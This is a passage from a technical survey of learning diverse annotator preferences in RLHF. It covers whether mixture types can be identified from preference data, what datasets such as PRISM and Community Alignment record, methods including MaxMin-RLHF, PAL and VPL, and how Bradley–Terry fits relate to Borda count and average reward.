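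To test their results, Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 questions, 120 of each of three kinds:

| Kind of question | τ | α | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 0.02 | 0.02 | Average the answers |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.35 | 0.02 | Personalise |
| Many hidden abstentions | 0.02 | 0.35 | Ask for more information |

All three kinds had the same set of values of μ. Each question received 512 single answers, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and an equal number of answers with an abstain option. An estimate of τ or α above 0.15 counted as high. Repeats alone identified persistent disagreement but could not separate hidden abstentions from noise, while the abstain option alone identified hidden abstentions but could not separate persistent disagreement from noise. Only the combination separated all three kinds. The rule for single answers always chose averaging,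 so its accuracy was one third by construction.

The simulated data come from the same constructions as the proofs, so the test checks the mathematics, not how people behave. In practice, even with 64 repeated pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so roughly one in seven of the mostly noisy questions would appear to have persistent disagreement. To guarantee the right decision on all 360 questions with 95% probability, the paper's formula requires about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 single answers per question. Estimating only the average τ over many questions requires far fewer.

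### Memory and change

Saravanan and colleagues also assume that repeated answers are independent given the annotator's preferences, which fails when people remember what they chose. If annotators copy a fraction ρ of their earlier answers from memory and otherwise answer afresh, the measured value is

measured τ = τ + ρ(1 − μ² − τ).

If nobody has a lasting preference and the vote splits 50–50, annotators who remember and repeat one answer in five produce a measured τ of 0.2, which is above the simulation's threshold. If a fraction δ of annotators instead replace their preferences with a random draw from the population between the two sessions, the measured value falls from τ to (1 − δ)τ. Measured τ therefore tends to overstate persistent disagreement when the delay between sessions is short and understate it when the delay is long.

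Nobody knows how much annotators remember of their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. On 200 trials the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as if they had picked it, and 91% of these swaps went undetected. People may have little conscious memory of their choices, but in some undetected cases their explanations fitted the response they had actually chosen. The experiment does not measure ρ, because it did not ask anyone to choose again.

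One precaution is to repeat questions after a substantial delay with the two responses in reverse order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this for ratings of how similar two responses are and found high consistency. Reversing the order also exposes people who always click on the same side, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

### How stable are annotators' answers?

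Preferences between responses seem less stable than such similarity ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These figures count a move to "about the same" as a change. They cannot be converted into τ because participants judged responses to their own queries, so there is no disagreement between people to compare them with.

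In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one annotator had rated two nearly identical prompts and responses. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, they found that 16.7% of annotators' scores for pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The researchers classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content as answers without any real preference behind them. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so this proportion doesn't show how common such answers are overall. An annotator's scores can also vary without changing which of two responses they prefer.

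People's choices can change with the instructions they receive. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) had participants choose between a chatbot's original answers and those of a version retrained to act less like an oracle on personal questions. They chose the retrained version 46% of the time under ordinary instructions and 53% of the time in a condition about self-discovery. If an analyst pooled these choices without recording the condition, the two sets of instructions could look like two types of people. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants also frequently revised their ratings after acting on a model's response, especially for accuracy and relevance.

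But people do have some lasting preferences of their own. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) recorded 8,103 choices by 19 computer scientists about what an AI research assistant should do, such as adding a section on datasets. A language model predicted a person's choices better from that person's past choices than from everyone's. In a follow-up study, however, returning participants disagreed with some of their earlier choices because their goals had changed.

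These findings suggest checking whether types belong to people or to occasions. The analyst can compare how an annotator's answers covary within a session and across sessions, using pairs of responses that differ in the same features. If types belong to people, the two covariances should be similar. If the covariance disappears across sessions, the fitted types describe moods, goals or readings of a prompt.

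### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never makes the best possible fit worse, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts ½ ln N from the log-likelihood for each free parameter, where N is the number of annotators. The parametric bootstrap instead simulates many data sets from the fitted K-type model, fits K and K + 1 types to each, and compares the resulting improvements in fit with the improvement on the real data. The usual chi-squared test does not work because a type with a share of zero can have any rewards without affecting the data.

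Either method can show that K types are too few, provided that the Bradley–Terry form is right for each type, but neither can show that the population consists of K groups. Suppose that on one pair, annotators' probabilities of choosing the first response are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each annotator answers three times, two equally large types with probabilities of 78.9% and 21.1% produce the same distribution of answers. Any other continuous spread can also be matched by a few types, because 2K − 1 answers per annotator about one pair determine only the averages of the first 2K − 1 powers of the probability, and some population of at most K types always has the same averages.

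With five answers per annotator, two types no longer fit the even spread exactly, but three do. BIC would typically select two types for samples of fewer than about 400 annotators and three for larger ones. It would never select four, since three fit perfectly. This population has no groups, so the number selected reflects how much data the analyst has.

The data also limit how many types are worth trying. For example, three types cannot be recovered from anonymous single comparisons of five items, however much adding the third improves the fit.

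### Restarting from different points

The solution that expectation–maximization reaches depends on its starting point. Running it from many random starting points reduces the risk of settling for a poor fit and may reveal different populations that fit equally well. Before comparing solutions, the analyst has to match up their types, since two runs may number them differently.

Keeping only the best run defeats the second purpose. For the earlier pair of populations whose percentages never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points, 10,000 votes on each of the ten pairs give the true population an expected log-likelihood advantage of less than 0.1. Two standard errors correspond to a difference of about 2, so an analyst should keep every solution whose log-likelihood is within about 2 of the best and report how much the shares and rewards differ among them.

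Agreement among runs from different starting points is only mild evidence that the solution is unique, because they may all lead to the same region. A more systematic check is to fix one type's share at 10%, 20% and so on, refit the other parameters each time, and plot the best log-likelihood against that share. A flat stretch means the data do not determine the share over that range.

### Testing on held-out annotators

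Types that describe the population should help predict the answers of people left out of the fit. The analyst estimates a new person's type from some of their answers and then predicts the rest. This guards against types that fit the quirks of particular annotators, but it requires several answers known to come from the same person. With only one answer per person, the test checks only the pooled percentages, so two populations with the same percentages get the same score.

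Accuracy is a poor measure of whether fitted types are real. Suppose a new annotator from the brevity and thoroughness population has compared A with B, and the analyst, who knows the true types perfectly, wants to predict their choice between B and C. The probability that they choose B is 54.3% if they picked A and 71.8% if they picked B. The best prediction is B in both cases, and it is right 62% of the time, exactly as often as a model with a single reward function. The log-likelihood of the held-out answers does improve, because the predicted probabilities are more accurate.

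Inconsistent answers also limit accuracy. If people repeat their answer a fraction R of the time when asked again, and their answers are independent given their preferences, a perfect model's accuracy would be between R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2. The 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a maximum accuracy between 74% and 85%. The study's reward model, which uses one set of weights for everyone, predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among held-out participants. The most that types, or any other improvement, could add would therefore be between 1 and 12 percentage points. These limits are rough because the repeat rate comes from only 46 answers.

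Better predictions for new annotators do not prove that types exist. If tastes vary continuously, or if some annotators are more careful than others, an annotator's answer to one comparison would also help predict their answer to the next. The mixture should therefore be compared with models of these alternatives, such as a continuous distribution of preferences, or a single reward function with a different level of care for each annotator. If a simpler model predicts equally well, the held-out data give no reason to believe in the types.

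In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalised models on the people whose preferences they had used for training. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned and compared models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled ratings. A personalised model described each person by a weighted combination of shared components, a softer version of types. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one. The result does not show whether the difference was small because participants want mostly the same things, because their preferences had changed in two years, or because each person had supplied too few ratings to learn from.

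## Which RLHF datasets allow types to be recovered?

Most preference datasets for language models have two responses to each prompt, so the comparison graph consists of separate pairs. N prompts give N pooled probabilities, but a mixture of K types has KN unknown reward gaps and K − 1 unknown shares. A single type always fits perfectly, with a gap of ln(P/(1 − P)) on a prompt where the first response wins a fraction P of the votes. Mixtures with any shares can fit equally well. The triangle test cannot distinguish between these explanations because no prompt has three responses.

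Annotator identifiers alone are not enough to recover types. If nobody else answered an annotator's questions, we can assign that annotator to any type and then choose that type's reward gaps on those questions to fit the answers.

Only the reward model links the prompts. In the linear reward model β·ψ, a type's preference vector β fixes its reward gap on every prompt, so the number of unknowns does not grow with the number of prompts. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, two types have 8,193 unknowns. But types found this way are only as credible as the assumptions that rewards are linear in those features and that each type has the same β and the same share on every prompt.

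In the earlier population, half the annotators have a preference weight of 2 and the other half −1. If the feature is length in paragraphs, the longer of two responses wins 57.5% of the votes when it is one paragraph longer but only 55.1% when it is two paragraphs longer. An analyst who assumes that reward is linear in length would correctly infer two types. But if the shorter response always has the same length, the same percentages could come from annotators who all think one extra paragraph is good and two are slightly less good. A third response to the same prompt would distinguish the two explanations, because annotators could then compare one extra paragraph with two. The longer response would win 57.5% of those votes if there are two types, and 47.5% if all annotators share one reward.

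As Liu and colleagues describe, developers often train the whole reward model on the comparisons, not just a linear layer on top of fixed features. A network trained that way can learn the curved shared reward, and then there is no reason to infer types from the data.

### What the datasets record

Meta's Community Alignment dataset collects choices from people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduced it and compared it with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgments about which of two responses is more helpful or harmless.

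| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotator identifiers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons per annotator | About 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | Up to 4 | 4 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Basis for recovering types | Shared features only | Linked answers and shared features | Linked answers, partly on shared prompts |

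Chidambaram and colleagues write that one pairwise choice per user "closely resembles real-world scenarios". This describes HH-RLHF as published, but Anthropic collected an average of about 1,470 comparisons per annotator. Publishing an arbitrary code for each annotator would have linked that person's comparisons. Without such codes, opposite types cancel out in the data, and researchers can identify other types only through shared features.

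Each comparison in OpenAI's summarization data, released with a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, also pairs two texts, but the public files include a code for the worker who made each choice. An analyst can therefore link a worker's answers across posts, and needs features mainly to relate one post to another.

A typical PRISM annotator made far more than the two or three linked choices that the identifiability results require. But each prompt has only one annotator, so those results apply only through the linear reward model. That model requires people's preferences to be independent of the comparisons they see, which may fail in PRISM because annotators wrote their own prompts. If people who want short answers also tend to ask different questions, a model with constant type shares will confound differences in topic with differences in taste.

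The later turns of a PRISM conversation add another dependence, because their responses come from whichever language model the annotator preferred in the first turn. This is harmless if the analyst fits a correct statistical model to the whole conversation by maximum likelihood, since the choice of language model depends only on answers already in the data. But it can bias methods that average over comparisons as though the pairs were random. Those methods should use only first turns, which leaves a median of six choices per annotator.

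Community Alignment comes closer to the conditions for recovery. Its choices among four responses distinguish opposite types, and many annotators answered some of the same prompts. Shared prompts can remove the need for features. If the same people choose among four responses on each of three prompts, up to five types are generically identifiable by Kruskal's theorem. Each prompt contributes a rank of 4 because it has four possible answers, and the total of 12 meets the theorem's requirement of 2 × 5 + 2 for five types.

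Ten annotators per prompt are too few to use this result in practice. Two types have six free reward gaps on each prompt, or 15,492 over the 2,582 shared prompts, while ten choices on each prompt would give only 25,820 answers. Analysts therefore still need features to combine evidence across prompts. Self-selected topics are also a problem, as in PRISM, because annotators wrote some of the opening prompts and all the later ones.

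A separate survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues has a better design for recovering types. They showed each of 15,000 people 20 prompts chosen at random from the same 60, with four responses to each, so about 500 people would have seen any given set of three prompts. A model with two types would have 361 unknowns, and the survey produced about 300,000 choices. They did not fit types. They scored each participant on two dimensions of values and found a single peak near the balanced position instead of separate clusters. That looks more like a continuous spread than a few types, but each score rests on only about seven choices, and that much noise could make two groups look like one.

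Collecting many choices from each person does not make up for having few people when estimating how common each type is. DRACULA (Balepur et al., 2026) contains an average of 426 choices from each of 19 computer scientists. That may be enough to tell these individuals apart, but if half of all computer scientists belonged to one type, the standard error of its estimated share would still be about 11 percentage points.

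### Converting choices into pairs

Converting a choice among four responses into pairs can also obscure what the choice means. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands each choice in Community Alignment into three comparisons, pairing the chosen response with each of the others, so 3,144 choices become 9,432 pairs. This is a reasonable way to describe the chosen responses, but each pair comes from a choice among four responses, not a choice between two.

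Suppose half the annotators give one response a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, while everyone gives the other three a reward of 0. The two types split every direct pairwise vote 50–50, but in a choice among all four, the first response wins 37.7% of the time and each of the others wins 20.8%. Expanding these choices into pairs therefore makes the first response appear to beat each of the others 64.5% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model would fit these figures perfectly, implying that everyone mildly prefers the first response. The analyst should instead keep each four-way choice together and fit it with the multinomial logit model.

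### Responses that are too similar

Annotator identifiers don't help to recover a difference in taste if the two responses in a pair never differ in the relevant way. In the linear model, d is the difference in features between the two responses. If d·v is zero for every pair, for some direction v in feature space, the annotators' answers contain no information about β·v.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that ordinary sampling comes close to this situation for some widely shared values. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. When they sampled four responses from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses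 this approach for three of the four responses in the first turn of each conversation.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn the values from PRISM. They replaced its human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that favoured one value at a time, then trained models on the results. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed the target value more strongly than the starting model only about half the time, close to chance. Using more diverse responses raised this to about 70–90%. Training on the original responses failed even though there were no types to disentangle, since every label in a given run came from one judge with one known preference.

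### Clusters and prototypes

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early method for fitting several rewards to language model preferences. It requires knowing who made each comparison, because it assigns each annotator to the reward function that makes all of that person's choices most likely. It alternates between this step and refitting each reward function to the annotators assigned to it, then trains a language model to improve the outcome for the worst-off group.

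GPT-4 played 60 annotators in a test of the clustering, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had put all 60 in the right group, and it did equally well on three such datasets. This shows that the algorithm works when annotators follow clear instructions about what to prefer, but real annotators may be less consistent and may not fall into two groups.

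Assigning each annotator wholly to one group also exaggerates the differences between types when each annotator gives few answers. Suppose there are two equally large types, and on every question one type chooses the first response 75% of the time and the other 25%. With three answers per annotator, the algorithm groups annotators by their majority answer and estimates 81% and 19%. With one answer per annotator, it estimates 100% and 0%, whatever the true types are. EM-DPO avoids this bias by giving each annotator a probability of belonging to each type.

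*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each user weights over K shared prototypes, so a user need not belong to a single type. It learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons and the weights from each user's own, so it needs a user identifier for each comparison. For a new user, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version that computes a user's reward as a dot product with the weighted average of the prototypes, so the reward is also a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards.

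Even unlimited answers from every user do not determine the prototypes in such a model. Suppose people differ only in how much they value detail, with weights between 0.2 and 0.8. Prototypes at 0.2 and 0.8 can describe everyone, and so can prototypes at 0 and 1. Someone with a weight of 0.35 is 25% of the way from the lower prototype to the higher one in the first description and 35% in the second. Both descriptions make the same predictions, so an analyst should not interpret the prototypes as real groups without a reason to believe that some users match each one exactly.

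Chen and colleagues tested PAL on comparisons of summaries, choices between generated images, and partly synthetic data built from Anthropic's collection of personas. They report accuracy competitive with strong baselines, but this does not show that the prototypes are correct. They also warn that rigid annotation rubrics "wash away heterogeneity". If a developer tells everyone to prefer concise answers, their choices may contain little evidence of who would otherwise have preferred long ones.

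### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each user by a list of hidden numbers instead of weights over prototypes. An encoder reads a user's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over these numbers. A decoder then computes the reward from the prompt, the response and a draw from that distribution. The paper tested VPL on three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks. The method requires data that shows which comparisons came from the same user, but it does not require the user's group.

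The training objective favours accurate predictions and penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from a standard normal. If the hidden numbers improve predictions too little to offset the penalty, the encoder can produce the same distribution for every annotator. The model then has only one reward function, a failure called posterior collapse.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find this failure in VPL and propose a remedy. For every real user, they add an invented one who made all the opposite choices, and they train the encoder to give the two users opposite means and similar variances. The invented users make it harder for the encoder to encode all users alike, but they provide no new evidence about the population.

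Their simplest test has one prompt about pets and two types who agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about dogs and cats. The harder tests use many prompts. There, each simulated user always picks the response that GPT-4 scored higher on one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows accuracy with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Pets, two types | Two criteria | Four criteria |
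|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 57.5% | 62.3% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 99.7% | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| Swap-guided learning | 100.0% | 63.3% | 61.6% |

The pets test is close to the favourable theoretical case, in which many people compare the same few items. With four criteria and many prompts, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried. The swap-guided method used the same kind of information and improved accuracy by 4.5 points over a single reward function. Since the comparisons were linked, VPL's collapse does not show that the types were unidentifiable.

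Avoiding collapse does not show that a model has recovered anything useful. With two criteria and a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, about 91% of VPL's hidden numbers varied between users, but its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for a single reward function.

### Types of attention

Chatbot companies hold another source of linked comparisons, because they sometimes show users two responses and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two responses with different models and use each person's history of choices to separate attentive users from casual ones. If μ is the probability that an attentive user prefers model A, they assume that a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

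1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where η lies between 0 and 1.

The choices determine only the product η(μ − 1/2). As Cai and Li point out, a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. In their main analysis, they therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error would be about 0.07, which is almost as large as the value of μ − 1/2 that the method depends on, 0.1.

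Assuming a shared μ also rules out real disagreement about which model is better. Suppose model A writes short responses and model B writes long ones. In the population described at the start, the brevity type would choose A 80% of the time, and the thoroughness type would choose it 20% of the time. Since η cannot be negative, the method would treat annotators of the thoroughness type as inattentive and discard their answers.

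### Types from unlinked comparisons

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, claim to extract diverse preferences from ordinary pairwise data without annotator identifiers. Their mixture lets the shares depend on the prompt x:

P(i beats j given x) = Σ π_k(x) σ(r_k(x, i) − r_k(x, j)).

A small neural network, the router, computes the shares, and each r_k is a linear function of features from a frozen reward model. This restriction on the rewards contributes most to recovery, because it forces each type to apply the same feature weights on every prompt. Letting the shares vary by prompt adds unknowns, which makes recovery harder unless the router is also restricted. If the router gave all the weight to one type on each prompt, the model would be equivalent to a single reward function that all annotators could share and that values different things on different prompts.

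The types in their experiments are rating criteria, not groups of people. The researchers converted the ratings on each criterion in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, into pairwise choices, then mixed the choices together without labels. They also removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, which made disagreement more common than in ordinary preference data.

For each criterion, they reported the accuracy of whichever fitted reward function did best. These accuracies averaged 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single reward function. Choosing the best of ten functions on test sets of only 53 to 104 pairs favours the mixture on RPR, but it does not explain the whole improvement, because an ensemble of the same size reached only 76.3% on RPR. A mixture with constant shares reached about 87%, which supports the view that the linear features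 matter more than the router.

Shen and colleagues equate the constant-share mixture with MaxMin-RLHF's approach, but MaxMin-RLHF assigns all of an annotator's comparisons to the same cluster. The constant-share mixture treats every comparison separately, so it discards the information about which comparisons came from the same annotator, which MaxMin-RLHF depends on.

Two of the ten functions fitted to RPR have almost opposite preferences:

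| Accuracy on RPR criterion | Function 1 | Function 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 9% | 96% |
| Scientific rigour | 13% | 95% |
| Factual accuracy | 8% | 96% |
| Creativity | 86% | 26% |
| Storytelling | 86% | 28% |
| Humour | 89% | 29% |

If such types had constant shares, their preferences would largely cancel out in unlinked comparisons. Shares that vary by prompt can help separate the types by giving more weight to one type's reward function on technical prompts and to the other's on requests for stories. But a single population that wants facts on technical prompts and creativity in stories could produce the same pattern.

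Shen and colleagues also prove that a single reward function has an "irreducible error" when preferences come from a mixture. Their proof measures this error against a predictor that is given the annotator's type. In the opening example's comparison of A with B, predicting the pooled probability of 56% gives an average log loss of 0.686, and using the type would reduce it to 0.500. But without the type, the true mixture also predicts 56% and has the same loss. On prompts with only two responses, a flexible single reward function can match the mixture exactly.

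In a second stage, the researchers train the router with explicit descriptions of what a user wants, using 50 labelled examples per criterion. The complete method reached 82.2% on RPR. When they instead trained the reward functions on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary pairwise comparisons from several sources, the method reached 81.1%, compared with 80.0% for a single reward function. With 699 test pairs in total, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so this more realistic test is little evidence that the mixture found types in the unlinked data.

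## What can be learned for training when the types cannot be recovered?

Some training goals require only the pooled votes, so a developer can pursue them without knowing the types. Others require every type's rewards. Maximising the average reward, a natural goal for a single model that serves everyone, requires more than the pooled votes but less than every type's rewards.

| Training goal | What the developer must know |
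|---|---|
| Produce responses that win the most votes | The pooled win probability for each pair |
| Maximise average reward | Each response's average reward across annotators |
| Give each group's favourite a proportional chance | The share of annotators who have each favourite |
| Do the best for the worst-off type | Every type's rewards, with a common zero point |
| Personalise | Every type's rewards, and some answers from each user |

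Identifying the worst-off type requires a common zero point because comparisons do not determine the constant added to each type's rewards. Suppose the brevity type's rewards all rise by 10. No vote changes, but the thoroughness type is now worse off whatever the model does, so the best choice for the worst-off type is B. If the thoroughness type's rewards rise by 10 instead, the best choice is A. A developer can remove the effect of these constants by measuring each type's gain over a fixed reference response.

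Ranking responses by their average reward avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one type's rewards raises every response's average equally. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking whichever constants the analyst picks. If everyone counts equally, that sum is the average reward.

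### What a single reward function learns

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of a model of the annotators. For each pair that annotators compare, the data determine the probability that the first response wins, and this is all the preference information they contain. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means choosing rewards that minimise

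Σ (frequency of the pair) × KL(pooled win probability ‖ fitted win probability),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a single reward function can produce the pooled probabilities, the fit recovers them exactly. Otherwise it settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the data if and only if drawing winners and losers independently, given the prompt, could produce the same win probabilities. They suggest that developers can meet this condition by generating "good" and "bad" responses separately. But the fitted reward then describes the difference between the two generators and does not show whether people agree with it.

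For a mixture, the compromise has a simple interpretation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted rewards rank items by Borda count, which here means an item's average probability of beating the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite list of items, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward that can take any value for each item. Apart from a small regularisation term, the best fit satisfies

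Σ_j σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) = Σ_j P(i beats j)

for every item i, where r̂ is the fitted reward. The right side is the item's total win rate. The left side rises with r̂_i, so an item with a higher total win rate gets a higher fitted reward.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Everyone always chooses the item they value more:

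| Annotators | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has the highest average reward and beats both Y and Z with 60% of the vote. Y beats Z with 90%, which raises Y's average win rate above X's. The fitted rewards are about 1.03 for X, 1.17 for Y and 0 for Z, so the model predicts that X beats Y 46% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer X.

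A developer who cares about winning votes can avoid this outcome without knowing the types. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose responses no other model could beat more than half the time. It uses the pooled win probabilities directly and would choose X here.

When each prompt has only two responses and the reward is unrestricted, ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by majority vote. Real reward models share features across prompts, so the theorem describes their behaviour only approximately.

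Borda count also depends on which responses the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types who follow the Bradley–Terry model:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Item 2 narrowly beats item 1, with 50.2% of the vote, but item 1 wins 57.5% against item 3, compared with 52.0% for item 2. If items 1 and 2 are equally common and item 3 makes up 2% of sampled responses, the fit ranks item 2 first. If item 3 makes up 4%, the fit ranks item 1 first. This discrepancy remains even with unlimited votes.

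Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of these questions, and the top choice in 136.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda and average rankings agree if annotators' deviations from the average reward are independent across items and have the same distribution for every item. These conditions exclude the hard case in which one response is controversial and another is not.

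For such cases, they propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. They trained it on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, without giving the model the criterion used for each comparison. They then scored each response by a very low quantile of its distribution, to penalise responses on which the two criteria conflicted. The best version scored a jailbroken response above a safe one on 13.4% of test prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

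The method is useful for flagging contested responses, but the width of the distribution is not a reliable measure of disagreement. The method treats the rewards of two responses as independent, even though the same annotator judged both. In the version with normal distributions, a single pair's votes also determine only the ratio of the average gap to the spread.

### Why votes do not determine the average

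Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of two populations that vote the same way but have average reward gaps of opposite sign. In one, half the annotators have a reward gap of +3 in favour of a response and half have −1. In the other, the gaps are +1 and −3. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, both populations split 50–50, but the average gap is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

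Bradley–Terry annotators would reveal this particular difference, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. The response would win 61.1% of the votes in the first population and 38.9% in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is not enough in general. One of their proofs keeps the average fixed while concentrating the preference in fewer and fewer people:

| Population | Average gap | Votes for first response | Votes needed to detect a lead |
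|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 20 |
| 10% have a gap of 10, the rest are indifferent | 1 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 1% have a gap of 100, the rest are indifferent | 1 | 50.5% | 40,000 |

The last column gives the approximate number of votes at which the lead reaches two standard errors. This number grows without limit, so no sample size that depends only on the average rewards can work for every population. Shirali and colleagues call the average ranking unlearnable from anonymous data in this sense. Their claim is about sample size, so it is consistent with the theorem that five items generically identify two types. If the exact probabilities determine the types, they also determine the average ranking, but learning it may take a very large number of votes.

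### Recovering the average from near-ties

The linear reward model β·ψ seems to offer a way out, because the average of β belongs to the odd part of the population, which single comparisons reveal. If two responses differ by s·v in their features, then for small s

pooled share ≈ 1/2 + (s/4) × (average of β·v).

The logistic curve has slope 1/4 at zero for every annotator, so the slope of the pooled share at zero is one quarter of the average of β·v, however the annotators divide into types.

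This works only for responses that are almost the same. Shirali and colleagues describe a response that 90% of people slightly prefer, with a reward gap of 0.5, and 10% find offensive, with a gap of −10.5. The average gap is −0.6, but the response wins 56% of the votes. Suppose the offence comes from crude jokes, and each person's reward gap is proportional to the number of jokes. The developer could then compare milder versions with the clean response:

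| Jokes, relative to the full response | Votes for the version with jokes | Implied average gap | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.0% | +0.24 | 400 |
| 50% | 50.6% | +0.05 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 48.7% | −0.51 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 49.3% | −0.58 | 160,000 |

The implied gap is four times the lead, scaled up to the full number of jokes. It has the wrong sign until the number of jokes falls below about 44% of the original. Once there are few enough jokes for it to be accurate, the developer needs tens of thousands of votes.

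Scaling up also assumes that rewards are exactly linear. People may enjoy one mild joke and dislike ten, so comparing zero jokes with one would reveal little about how they rate the full response. Without linearity, the developer could write a chain of versions, each slightly cruder than the last, and add up the average gaps. Ten equal steps would require about 40,000 votes in total for the same standard error of 0.1, but few projects could build such a chain for every prompt. And if people cannot notice very small differences and pick at random, the slope at zero is zero whatever they think of the full response.

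### What information about annotators buys

Linked answers provide a cheaper, approximate correction. Shirali and colleagues expand the pooled share around the average reward gap m:

pooled share ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)·V,

where V is the variance of the gap across annotators. Direct preference optimization in effect uses only the first term. Anonymous answers cannot supply V, but pairs of answers from the same person can. The share who choose the first response twice, minus the square of the pooled share, is the variance of people's win probabilities, and dividing it by σ′(m)² gives an estimate of V.

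How much the correction helps depends on the population. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of 2 and half have −1, so the average is 0.5. A single Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.30, and the corrected equation gives 0.51. For A against B in the brevity and thoroughness population, the correction makes the estimate worse, moving it from 0.24 to 0.38 when the true average is 0.28. The expansion leaves out the skewness of people's reward gaps, which matters as much as the variance term when preferences are weak and the groups are unequal.

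The average reward can be recovered exactly from much richer data. Suppose the types are equally common and one annotator of each type labels every pair. When all K annotators agree, the odds that they chose the first response are the product of the types' individual odds. The log of this product is K times the average reward gap. A developer can therefore recover the average reward by fitting a single model, with its reward gaps multiplied by K, to the unanimous votes.

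If the types have unequal shares, the developer can choose annotators in the same proportions. For the brevity and thoroughness types, the developer could ask three people of the first type and two of the second to compare A with B. All five agree 2.56% of the time, and 80% of these unanimous votes are for A. Dividing the log-odds, ln 4, by five gives exactly the average gap, about 0.277.

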